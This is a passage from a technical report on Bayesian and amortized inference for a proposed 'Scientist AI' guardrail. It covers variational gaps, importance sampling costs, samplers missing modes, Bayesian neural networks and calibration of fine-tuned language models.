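A richer family reduces the approximation gap. A common choice is a normalizing flow, which turns a simple distribution into a more complicated one through a series of reversible steps. In the temperature example, any family that allows for correlation would remove the 0.83 nats and leave only the network's 0.11. But the benefit depends on the training objective. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) reports that flows helped substantially when training minimized KL(P ‖ Q), but only marginally when it minimized KL(Q ‖ P).

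A language model that writes explanations can represent a very rich family of distributions, because each word can depend on all the earlier ones. For a Scientist AI, the amortization gap is therefore likely to be a bigger problem than the limits of that family.

A larger network can reduce the amortization gap. When Cremer and colleagues widened the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units, the gap on clothing images fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats with the independent family. But in a separate test on images outside the training set, a larger encoder did worse than a standard encoder with a normalizing flow, because the larger one overfitted. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends limiting the encoder's capacity for this reason. Overfitting should be less of a problem for a Scientist AI that can keep generating new simulated cases, but a larger network needs more computation for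 every query.

Per-query refinement starts from the network's answer and optimizes it for each query. In the temperature example, it would correct the misplaced mean, but the 0.83 nats would remain. *ELPAC* (2026) applies it to a model that estimates how far a patient's disease has progressed. Fifty optimization steps per patient improved the estimates in every simulated dataset. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar procedure on maths problems, alternating between writing out the reasoning and adjusting a hidden vector that guides it.

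By the earlier rule of thumb, an optimization step takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, so fifty steps through the whole network would take about 150 times as much as a direct answer. For language models, Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Amortized Latent Steering* that techniques such as iterative refinement take 10 to 100 times as much computation as standard generation. Their alternative calculates one correction in advance and applies it to every query. On maths benchmarks, it ran two to five times faster than iterative methods and did at least as well as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. However, because the correction is the same for every query, it can't fix an error specific to one of them.

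Refinement can also serve as a test. Margossian and Blei suggest running a few refinement steps after training to see whether the ELBO improves. This would give LawZero one way to start measuring the Predictor's computational uncertainty, if it can write a suitable bound for questions in ordinary language. If the ELBO improves, the original answer had some error. If it doesn't, the answer may still be inaccurate, since on difficult problems the ELBO may not rise until after many steps.

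### What importance weighting costs

Importance weighting treats the network's answer as a proposal distribution. The system draws explanations from it and gives each one the weight P(x, z) / Q(z), as the experiment by Ruan and colleagues did with sampled thoughts. For the untrained network on the wet lawn, the weights are 0.54, 0.24 and 0.06, the ratios calculated earlier. Their average is 0.28, which is the evidence. The two explanations that include rain have a combined weight of 0.60 out of a total of 0.84, so weighting gives the correct posterior of 0.71 even though the network is untrained.

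That works because there are only three explanations. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting the number of samples needed is roughly

e^KL(P ‖ Q)

A divergence of 10 nats requires about 22,000 samples, and one of 50 nats requires about 5 × 10²¹. This divergence runs from the target to the proposal, the opposite order from the variational gap, and the two can differ greatly. For the narrow approximation to the two temperatures, KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.83 nats but KL(P ‖ Q) is 3.4, because the posterior often produces pairs that the approximation almost never proposes. The formula gives about 31 samples, but that is too few because the theorem also allows for typical fluctuations in the log weight. These exceed 6 nats here, so a reliable answer could take thousands of samples.

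An independent proposal with a variance of 1 for each station does much better. Its KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.83 nats, its log-weights fluctuate by less than 1 nat, and a few dozen samples should give a reasonable estimate. It is therefore better for a proposal to be too wide than too narrow. But the divergences add up across independent problems, so with 25 such pairs of stations the total is about 21 nats, and the system would need around a billion samples.

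Long explanations have the same problem. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses importance weighting to tighten the ELBO for written reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens. If the proposal differs from the target by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the divergence reaches 50 nats after 5,000 tokens. Sequential Monte Carlo can reduce the problem by reweighting candidates while they are still incomplete. *LeAct* (2026) instead simplifies the weights, keeping the part that measures how well the reasoning predicts an expert's action and dropping the part that corrects for the proposal. Dropping that correction removes the guarantee that the bound would become exact with unlimited samples.

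A guardrail needs accurate estimates of small probabilities. The relevant divergence for these estimates is from the posterior restricted to harmful outcomes to the proposal. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, showed that such an estimate converges exactly when the number of samples far exceeds the weight that a typical draw from the restricted posterior would receive. A system that samples from the exact posterior would need well over 10,000 draws to estimate a one-in-10,000 chance of harm. It could need far fewer if it sampled from a proposal that produces harmful scenarios more often, and then gave those scenarios less weight.

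### Averaging over the Explainer's statements

Bengio and colleagues propose a run-time procedure that takes a plain average over explanations. More draws reduce the sampling noise, but they don't correct errors in the Predictor's probabilities. If the Predictor put the chance of rain given wet grass at 0.6 instead of 0.71, its answer for the lawn next door would approach 0.64 instead of 0.74 as it averaged more draws.

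The design does address the approximation gap, because the Explainer can arrange its statements in a chain so that the Predictor evaluates each one given those before it. In the wet lawn example, the system could first draw whether it rained, then use that result to draw whether the sprinkler ran. A good Predictor would then almost never produce a wet lawn with neither rain nor the sprinkler as a cause. The independent approximation gave that combination a probability of 18%, even though its individual probabilities were correct.

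A developer could add importance weights to correct the Predictor's remaining errors. This would help if the Predictor estimates how often it rains, and how often rain wets the grass, more accurately than it infers rain from wet grass. The number of samples would be manageable if only a few statements matter. Ten yes-or-no statements have 1,024 combinations, so a proposal that treats them all as equally likely is at most 6.9 nats from the posterior, and the system could check every combination. With 100 statements the maximum is 69 nats, and correcting a gap that large would take far too many samples. The Explainer therefore has to find the few statements that matter, because weighting cannot recover an explanation that it never proposes.

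## When a sampler misses plausible explanations

Suppose two theories fit all the evidence so far. Under the first, which has a posterior probability of 99%, a proposed action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. Under the second, which has a posterior probability of 1%, the chance is 90%. The overall probability of harm is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 1%, and nine-tenths of that comes from the less likely theory. A network that never generates the less likely theory will estimate 0.1%, however many samples it draws. The guardrail described earlier allows only actions rated below 0.6%, so it would allow this action based on the network's estimate, even though the correct probability is above the limit.

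### Why training barely penalizes an omission

Variational inference minimizes KL(Q ‖ P), which averages over explanations drawn from the network's own distribution, Q. Suppose Q leaves out theories with a total posterior probability of m and gets the relative probabilities of the rest exactly right. Each remaining theory is then 1/(1 − m) times too likely, so

KL(Q ‖ P) = −log(1 − m)

Leaving out a theory with 1% posterior probability therefore adds 0.01 nats to the loss. In the earlier example of two weather stations, an error of 0.2 degrees in one mean temperature added 0.11 nats. Correcting that error would lower the loss about ten times as much as finding the theory under which the action is dangerous. Even leaving out half the posterior probability adds only 0.69 nats.

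The opposite order, KL(P ‖ Q), averages over explanations drawn from the posterior, and its penalty for missing one has no upper limit. The penalty is 0.08 nats if Q gives the 1% theory a probability of one in a million, and infinite if Q gives it zero. Researchers call KL(Q ‖ P) mode-seeking and KL(P ‖ Q) mode-covering. If the posterior for a temperature has equal, narrow peaks at 0 and 10 degrees and Q must be a single bell curve, the mode-seeking objective puts Q on one peak, while the mode-covering objective centres Q on 5 degrees, which is almost certainly wrong, and makes it wide enough to include both peaks.

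*A Unified Framework for Data-Free One-Step Sampling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) associates mode-seeking with restricted families like this one. If Q can represent any distribution, both objectives have the same minimum, the posterior. But a network trained on its own samples may never reach the posterior. If the network gives a theory a probability of one in a billion, it will generate that theory about once in a billion samples, and until it does, the loss contains no direct information about the theory.

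Mode-covering training needs samples from the posterior, which are usually unavailable. A simulator avoids this problem because each simulated case comes with the theory that produced it, and log loss on such cases is a mode-covering objective. The inference machine in the 2025 design would train this way, but its cases would come from the world model, so its training would never include a theory that the world model misses.

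### Mountains and an altimeter

An MCMC walk's chance of crossing between two modes falls steeply with the distance between them. If a posterior consists of two equal bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 8 units apart, the probability density halfway between them is about 0.07% of its peak value. At 16 units apart, it is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the peak value. A walk that takes small steps has to pass through this low-density region to cross. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, warn that sampling all the modes can take exponentially longer when they are small and far apart. *General-purpose post-sampling reweighting method for multimodal target measures* (2026) divides the task into finding the modes, sampling within each one and estimating their relative weights, and notes that practical MCMC methods are usually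 efficient only at sampling within a mode.

Bengio and colleagues compare searching for theories to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Each location is a theory, and its altitude is the theory's probability. Patterns in the terrain can suggest where unvisited mountains might be, but only visiting every spot guarantees finding them all. Bengio and colleagues call this the exploration challenge, and suggest giving the system all existing human scientific theories as hypotheses to evaluate, so that it would miss only theories no scientist has proposed.

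That should help a great deal with questions in established science. It may help less when a guardrail has to evaluate a new kind of action by an advanced AI, because the action may be dangerous in a way nobody has thought of yet.

The exploitation challenge is to map a mountain accurately after finding it. A network might get a theory's details slightly wrong, so that the parts don't quite fit together. Bengio and colleagues expect this to be easier to handle, using the confidence intervals and safety margins described earlier. But an interval based on the theories the network has found may not reflect the effect of a theory it has missed.

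### Forty modes in fifty dimensions

To measure how often samplers miss modes, researchers use targets whose modes they know. The sampler can calculate a score for any point, like prior times likelihood for a theory, but it gets no samples from the target. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 samplers on targets that included a mixture of 40 equally likely bell curves. In two dimensions, every method except the simplest, which treats the dimensions as independent, reached all the modes. In 50 and 200 dimensions, only the diffusion-based samplers avoided losing modes. These start with random noise and move it toward the target in many small steps.

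Blessing and colleagues tested samplers on a harder target, a distribution over 784-pixel images of clothing. They scored coverage from 0, for a sampler that produces only one of the ten types of clothing, to 1, for one that produces all ten equally often. No sampler scored above 0.63, and those that kept more variety produced poor images. Sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.87 on smaller images of digits but 0 on clothing. Its resampling step, which copies promising candidates and discards the rest, was partly why it lost modes in high dimensions. Removing that step preserved more modes but worsened the ELBO.

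He, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *No Trick, No Treat* that nearly all successful neural samplers depend on the target's gradient, which shows the direction in which probability rises fastest. When they removed the gradient term from a diffusion-based sampler trained on a mixture of 40 bell curves, the distance between its samples and the target rose from 0.07 to 1.50 with KL(Q ‖ P) training, and from 0.05 to 4.41 with trajectory balance, the GFlowNet loss. The samplers had covered all 40 modes before training began, so they lost modes during training rather than failing to find them. This is a concern for Scientist AI because a theory written in words has no such gradient, since a sentence can't change by an infinitesimal amount.

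He and colleagues also compared neural samplers with parallel tempering, which runs several MCMC walks at different temperatures and lets them swap positions. A higher temperature flattens the target. On the wet lawn, doubling the temperature replaces each ratio of probabilities with its square root, so a walk at "rain only" accepts adding the sprinkler one time in three instead of one in nine. Almost all the neural samplers needed several orders of magnitude more evaluations of the target than running parallel tempering first and then training a diffusion model on its samples.

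This result is unfavorable to amortized inference, but each network in the comparison learned only one target, so it couldn't spread its training compute over many questions or apply patterns from one problem to another.

Tempering can also miss precise theories, which tend to occupy a small region. Suppose a narrow mode has 75% of the probability and a mode twice as wide has the other 25%. At a temperature of 10, the narrow mode's share falls to about 37%. In 20 dimensions, with the same ratio of widths in each, it falls to about four in a million, so the hotter walks would almost never visit the better theory. *Diffusion-based Annealed Boltzmann Generators* (2026) shows modes appearing abruptly in this way as a tempered target cools. Diffusion blurs the target with noise instead of flattening it, which keeps each mode's share stable. However, networks that learned the diffusion path often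 got the shares wrong, probably because most of the training objectives are nearly insensitive to them.

The problem arises because the target's slope near one mode gives almost no information about the height of a distant mode. In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026), a sampler that followed only the slope gave two distant modes the wrong proportions, while a trained diffusion model got them right. But diffusion models of this kind learn from samples of the target, and a Scientist AI wouldn't have samples of its posterior.

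Newer methods are designed to work without such samples. *Progressive Inference-Time Annealing of Diffusion Models for Sampling from Boltzmann Densities* (2025) trains a diffusion model at a high temperature, where modes are easier to reach, and then adapts it to generate samples at lower temperatures. In *Bridge Matching Sampler*, Blessing, Richter and colleagues (2026) limit how much the sampler changes in each round of training, so it loses fewer modes. They report sampling at unprecedented scales while preserving diversity, including on high-dimensional molecular problems. These methods are progress on targets that have gradients, but they don't show how to search a space of written theories.

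### A perfect score with most of the target missing

A developer may not notice that a mode is missing, because the usual checks examine only samples that the network generated. One such check is the effective sample size (ESS), which measures how even the importance weights are. For n samples with weights w, the ESS as a share of n is

ESS = (Σw)² / (n × Σw²)

It equals 1 when all the weights are the same. The wet lawn shows what it can miss. One sampler below proposes each of the three explanations a third of the time, and the other always proposes rain alone:

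| Sampler | ESS | Average weight | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each explanation a third of the time | 0.67 | 0.28 | wrong proportions |
| Rain alone every time | 1.00 | 0.18 | omits 36% of the posterior |

The sampler that never proposes the sprinkler gets a perfect ESS. The average weight does reveal the omission, because it is 0.18 when it should equal the evidence, 0.28. But this check requires an independent estimate of the evidence, and it doesn't reveal the wrong proportions.

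The same thing happened in the 2024 benchmark. On the 50-dimensional mixture, the simplest method had an ESS of 0.997 even though it found only one of the 40 modes. Its ELBO was 3.69 nats below the log evidence. That gap is log 40, exactly the amount by which leaving out the other 39 modes lowers the ELBO. A diffusion-based sampler that reached all the modes fell 13.28 nats short, partly because its bound is looser. A developer who chose the sampler with the higher ELBO would have picked the one that missed 97.5% of the target.

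*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) proposes searching for peaks separately, from many random starting points, and comparing their estimated probabilities with how often the sampler visits them. On synthetic targets, this method estimated the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7% as much compute as training. A further test checks whether the search looks complete. Of 60 runs, 16 passed, and 15 of those gave estimates accurate to within 0.01. In the exception, the search had found only four of eight peaks.

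Such a check can reveal missing explanations but can't prove that the sampler found them all. Xu proved that no finite number of evaluations can rule out a large mode in an unsearched region. If each of 1,000 searches has a one-in-10,000 chance of reaching a mode, they will all miss it about 90% of the time.

A guardrail would need just this kind of assurance. If the network reports a probability of harm r and has missed theories with a total posterior probability of m, the true probability could be as high as

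(1 − m) × r + m

If the reported value is 0.1% and the threshold is 1%, the action is certain to be below the threshold only if m is less than about 0.9%. No test can establish that m is this small without some assumption about the theories nobody has examined.

### How much a wider search helps

One remedy is off-policy training, which trains the network on explanations it would rarely generate itself. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, tested it on a posterior over diagrams of cause and effect among five variables. There are about 29,000 such diagrams, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly. They measured error with a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is zero for a perfect match. When the network trained only on its own samples, the error was 0.277 with trajectory balance and 0.306 with KL(Q ‖ P). More exploratory samples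 reduced the error to 0.0005 with trajectory balance but raised it to 0.656 with KL(Q ‖ P). *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to noisy training, caused by the importance weights that KL(Q ‖ P) needs for samples from another source.

This is strong evidence for off-policy training in a space that a computer can search thoroughly. The benefit may be much smaller in a space of 2³⁰⁰ theories. If a missing theory requires ten choices that the network would never make, and random exploration makes each one 1% of the time, exploration will find the theory about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

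A replay buffer, which stores earlier samples for reuse, can keep a network from forgetting a good theory it has already found. In the benchmark by Blessing and colleagues, a method with such a buffer needed about 590,000 evaluations on the 50-dimensional mixture, while one diffusion-based sampler needed 480 million, but the buffered method still lost modes. Supplying likely modes at the start helps more directly with exploration. According to *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026), locating modes from preliminary samples reduces mode collapse, although the sampler can remain inaccurate. This somewhat supports the plan to start a Scientist AI with human theories.

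Language models could propose more candidate explanations. Bengio and colleagues think they may be well suited to this because people often write about causes and explanations, but they don't test the idea. A language model can go straight from "it rained" to "the sprinkler ran" without passing through the improbable case where both happened. A poor suggestion does little harm, because the system can still score it by prior times likelihood. But a language model is likely to miss explanations that people rarely write about, and copies of the same model will tend to miss the same ones.

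The 2026 design already requires the Explainer, when explaining why someone made a claim, to include the possibility that the claim is true. A developer could add a similar rule for guardrails, requiring the Explainer to suggest several ways each proposed action could cause harm. The system would then be less likely to report a low risk only because the Explainer had left out harmful explanations, though it could still miss the one that matters.

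## Uncertainty over the weights of a neural network

Researchers applied Bayes' rule to the weights of neural networks long before anyone proposed using a network to sample explanations. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and ordinary training gives each one a single value. The Bayesian version, which David MacKay and Radford Neal developed in the 1990s, treats the weights as unknown. The prior is usually a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, and the likelihood measures how well a given setting of the weights predicts the training labels. The posterior predictive is the average of the network's answers over the plausible settings of its weights.

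The average matters when those settings disagree. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found that for some test photographs, some sampled networks gave the correct label a probability near 1 and others near 0. Many of these networks were individually overconfident, but their average was well calibrated.

A Scientist AI needs a posterior over explanations rather than weights, and would produce it using one network with one set of weights. Research on uncertainty over weights is therefore only indirectly relevant, but it includes the most careful tests of what accurate Bayesian inference adds to a neural network and how much computation it requires.

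### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The most accurate practical way to sample the weights is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that replaces the random walk with long, directed slides. Imagine a landscape in which each location is a setting of all the weights and the height is −log(prior × likelihood), so that good settings lie in valleys. Each round has four steps:

1. Push a frictionless puck from its current location with a random speed and direction.
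2. Calculate the slope under the puck, adjust its velocity, move it a tiny distance, and repeat many thousands of times.
3. Add up the puck's height and its energy of motion at the start and at the end. A perfect simulation would conserve this total. If the total has risen by E, accept the new location with probability e^−E, and otherwise return to the start.
4. Save the weights at the current location and push again.

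The log-likelihood is a sum with one term for each training example, so computing the exact slope in step 2 or the exact heights in step 3 requires a pass through the whole dataset. Only the push needs no data. Ordinary training can estimate the slope from a small batch of examples, because it only has to reach a low point and the errors tend to cancel out. In HMC, those errors would change the puck's energy and make the samples follow the wrong distribution.

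The steps also have to be tiny. In a test by Izmailov and colleagues, the average acceptance probability was 72% at the smallest step size they tried and 22% at one ten times larger.

### Sixty million passes through the data

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They used a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and a text network on film reviews from IMDB. For CIFAR-10 they ran three chains of 290 rounds. Each round took 70,248 slope calculations, and each calculation was a full pass through the training images, for a total of about 61 million passes. Ordinary training took 500 passes, so HMC used roughly 120,000 times as much computation. Discarding the first 50 rounds of each chain left 720 sampled networks.

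HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on all three datasets, ahead of ordinary training and an ensemble of 50 networks. Its calibration was similar to that of the other Bayesian methods and the ensemble. The results for CIFAR-10 include a test on photographs corrupted in 16 ways, such as by added noise:

| Method | Accuracy | Same top answer as HMC | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
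| One network, ordinary training | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Variational, independent weights | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| MCMC with small batches | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |

The 94.0% for HMC is the agreement between one chain and the other two. The chains hadn't converged on the same distribution for every weight, but a standard test found little difference between them for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. Different weights can give the same answers, so a sampler can represent the useful variety in predictions without visiting every mode. A Scientist AI may not benefit from this in the same way, because two theories that fit the same data can make different predictions about whether an action is dangerous.

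The poor result on corrupted photographs surprised Izmailov and colleagues, because researchers often recommend Bayesian methods for unfamiliar data. They suggest that each sampled network fits the training data less closely than an ordinarily trained one. Averaging the sampled networks' predictions more than makes up for this on clean photographs, but not on corrupted ones. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, a single network sampled with HMC got about 20% right at one level of added noise, while an ordinary network got nearly 60%.

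The small-batch method in the table was also more robust than a variant that agreed with HMC more often (92.7%) but scored only 76.4% on corrupted photographs. The robustness researchers had credited to Bayesian methods may therefore come partly from poor approximation of the posterior. This casts some doubt on Bengio's expectation that a Bayesian system would cope better with unfamiliar situations. However, these experiments used a vague prior over weights, whereas Scientist AI's prior favours short causal theories, which may generalize better.

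### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues had reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) that the correct posterior predicts worse than ordinary training. They sampled similar image and text networks with a small-batch form of MCMC, and got much better predictions by raising the posterior to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. Parallel tempering does the reverse, by heating the posterior. If one setting of the weights is three times as probable as another, a temperature of 0.1 makes it 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as probable. The effect is like counting every training example ten times.

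On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 gave clearly better results, and even a temperature of 0.0001 beat both the true posterior and a single ordinary network. Wenzel and colleagues asked what use a more accurate approximation would be if the true posterior is poor.

Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each photograph. The copies add information that the likelihood doesn't properly account for, and cooling partly makes up for this. Using the original code, they found that lowering the temperature to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation but reduced it from 86.9% to 85.2% without. On the film reviews, HMC did best at a temperature of 1.

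Other researchers found more than one cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect* (2021) reproduced the effect with any one of the three factors in its title. Curation here means selecting the examples that go into a dataset. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation accounts for only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) states more generally that a wrong prior or likelihood makes cooling helpful only if the resulting posterior underfits, or fits the data too loosely.

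These explanations suggest that Bayes' rule is largely not at fault, but the practical problem remains. The cooled, augmented run reached 91.1%, while HMC without augmentation reached 89.6% and used vastly more computation. A developer may gain more from correcting the model, or from a trick that compensates for its faults, than from computing its posterior more accurately.

### Cheaper approximations

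Deep ensembles, introduced by Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues in 2017, are the simplest substitute. Training, storing and running N networks takes N times the compute and memory of one. The networks usually settle in different valleys, but the ensemble doesn't show how wide each valley is or how much probability it should get. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) write in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* that an ensemble validly approximates the posterior only in special cases. Yet in the HMC comparison, the ensemble came closer to the reference than the variational method did.

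A Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of one trained network, using the curvature of the landscape to set the width in each direction. It needs no retraining, but it covers only one valley and assumes that valley has a simple shape. The full curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is 14 trillion entries for 3.8 million weights, so developers simplify the matrix or apply the method to part of the network. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applied it to one layer of each "expert", a specialized block within some language models, and improved calibration without changing the original training.

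Variational training learns a mean and a variance for every weight. Earlier versions struggled with large networks. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) developed IVON, an optimizer that needs almost the same amount of computation as Adam, the standard optimizer. At each step, IVON draws a random set of weights from the current bell curves, calculates the slope of the loss there, and uses it to update the means and variances. To limit computation, it ignores correlations between weights and, like Laplace, covers a single valley.

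Shen and colleagues used IVON to train three versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. The largest, with 773 million parameters, had a perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for the same model trained with a version of Adam. The improvement is small, about 0.03 nats per token, but it shows that a distribution over every weight need not make a language model worse or much more expensive to train.

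Better calibration required more computation per query. Calibration error is usually measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, this error was 3.8 percentage points for the better of two ordinary training methods. IVON's error was 3.5 points when it used only the mean weights and 2.2 when it averaged the answers of 64 sampled networks, which takes 64 passes per answer.

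Training overhead remains low in later work. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) measured 0.8% to 4.2% more training time than Adam, with the largest increase on the largest model. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) added a correction that improved IVON's results on a 125-million-parameter GPT-2, but tripling the batch size worked about as well with the same amount of computation. Both GPT-2 models are very small by 2026 standards.

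MCMC has also become faster. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as the initial training, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. In one of their examples, the calibration error of an image network with 73 million parameters fell from 1.4 to 0.5 points. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes a small-batch sampler that beat deep ensembles on a language model with 10.8 million parameters. These samplers use approximate slopes instead of HMC's exact ones and usually skip its acceptance test. Prediction also requires running many networks, which Sommer and Rügamer estimate can take up to 1,000 times as long as running one, even when ten processors share the work.

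### Adding uncertainty to a finished language model

For large language models, researchers usually keep the original weights fixed and put a distribution over a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, freezes each large table of weights and learns a correction formed by multiplying two thin tables. A layer with 3,584 inputs and outputs has 12.8 million weights, but a rank-8 correction needs only about 57,000 numbers. A Bayesian version learns a posterior over some or all of those numbers and typically averages the predictions from about ten draws for each answer.

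Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, applied this to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, the largest Bayesian language model up to that time. Their method, ScalaBL, learns just eight means and eight variances per adapted layer. An earlier method, BLoB, learns a variance for every number in one of the two thin tables, which adds about 40% to the parameters being trained on the 7-billion-parameter model. The calibration errors on three sets of multiple-choice questions, in percentage points, were:

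| Questions | Model size | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ensemble of 3 | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (small) | 7 billion | 20.1 | 19.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Winogrande (small) | 32 billion | 12.9 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7 billion | 10.1 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 32 billion | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 6.4 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 32 billion | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

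The Bayesian methods cut the smaller model's calibration error by more than half, with little change in accuracy. The larger model was better calibrated to begin with, and its gains were much smaller, with none on OpenBookQA. With the larger model, the Laplace approximation ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics card.

Also, only a small part of the 32-billion-parameter model is Bayesian. ScalaBL added 2,064 parameters, half of them means and half variances, so its posterior covers 1,032 numbers. The posterior represents uncertainty about the fine-tuning, but not about what the model learned from its original training text.

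Other results are more favourable. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting calibration error by up to 84% on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) found that IVON beat both BLoB and Laplace with minimal overhead. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by adding as much random variation to a finished adapter as possible without losing too much accuracy.

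### Whether the gains justify the price

Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning. Sommer and Rügamer make a related case for sampling. They note that people increasingly use language models to make decisions, such as sorting medical cases, and argue that these models should detect when they lack the data to answer. They concede that the benefit for open-ended writing is still unclear. In one of their examples, sampling 218 million of Llama 3's 8 billion parameters raised a score for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but slightly worsened the model's predictions of English text.

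Some researchers who build these methods have reported results that support the sceptical reading. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared Bayesian fine-tuning with temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by a single number chosen on held-out examples. Temperature scaling takes almost no computation and was often competitive on the standard tests. On Winogrande, all the methods converged to similar performance as the training set grew. This is expected under Bayes' rule, since more data narrows the posterior, but it leaves less for Bayesian fine-tuning to improve when data is plentiful.

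Temperature scaling applies the same correction to familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the Bayesian methods can help more when the questions change. In the 2025 experiments by Samplawski and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on grade-school science had a calibration error of 23.3 points on undergraduate chemistry questions. An ensemble reduced this to 19.5 points, BLoB to 16.2 and Laplace to 14.3. All three methods helped, but even the smallest of these errors is far too large for a guardrail with a 1% threshold.

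A developer could still put a distribution over the weights of a Scientist AI's Predictor to see how much its answers vary between plausible versions of the network. But this would multiply the computation required. Averaging over 100 sampled explanations with each of ten sets of weights would take 1,000 answers to the original question, whereas a single network trained to estimate its own uncertainty would need only 100.

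## Whether a single network can report what it does not know

A single network that reported its own uncertainty would save the computation of running many sampled networks. One probability isn't enough to show this uncertainty. Heads has a probability of 0.5 on the next toss both for the fair coin described earlier and for the coin with either two heads or two tails. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin but 0.5 for the other, because one head proves that both its sides are heads.

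A joint prediction, which gives a probability to several outcomes together, therefore reveals a difference that the prediction for one toss hides. It also measures it. If p is the coin's unknown chance of heads, then

P(two heads) − P(heads)² = variance of p

The variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the other coin, which is the largest variance a probability can have.

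A guardrail may need to distinguish independent risks from uncertainty about a theory that applies to many actions. Suppose it rates each of 100 similar actions as 1% likely to cause harm. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 63%. If the 1% is instead the chance that a theory is true under which every such action is harmful, the chance of any harm is only 1%, but all 100 actions would cause harm if the theory were true. A single safe trial would rule out that theory.

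### Why single outcomes can't teach an honest spread

The direct approach is to train a network to output a distribution over p, which researchers call a second-order prediction. An accurate one puts all its weight on 0.5 for the fair coin, and half on each of 0 and 1 for the other coin.

The difficulty is that training data usually contain one outcome per question. Let L(R, outcome) be the loss for reporting the distribution R. If the honest belief about p has mean m, the expected loss is

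m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails)

This formula depends on the belief only through its mean, which is 0.5 for both coins. Any report therefore has the same expected loss for either coin, so no choice of L can make the honest report the single best one in both cases. Log loss rewards the right mean and ignores the spread, and no other loss can reward the right spread.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) studied the problem for both categories and numerical quantities in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They concluded that no loss on single outcomes seems to reward honest second-order predictions. Their theorems cover losses with particular properties and leave a few cases open, but the argument from the mean doesn't depend on those properties. They also concluded that second-order learning has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences how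 much uncertainty the network reports.

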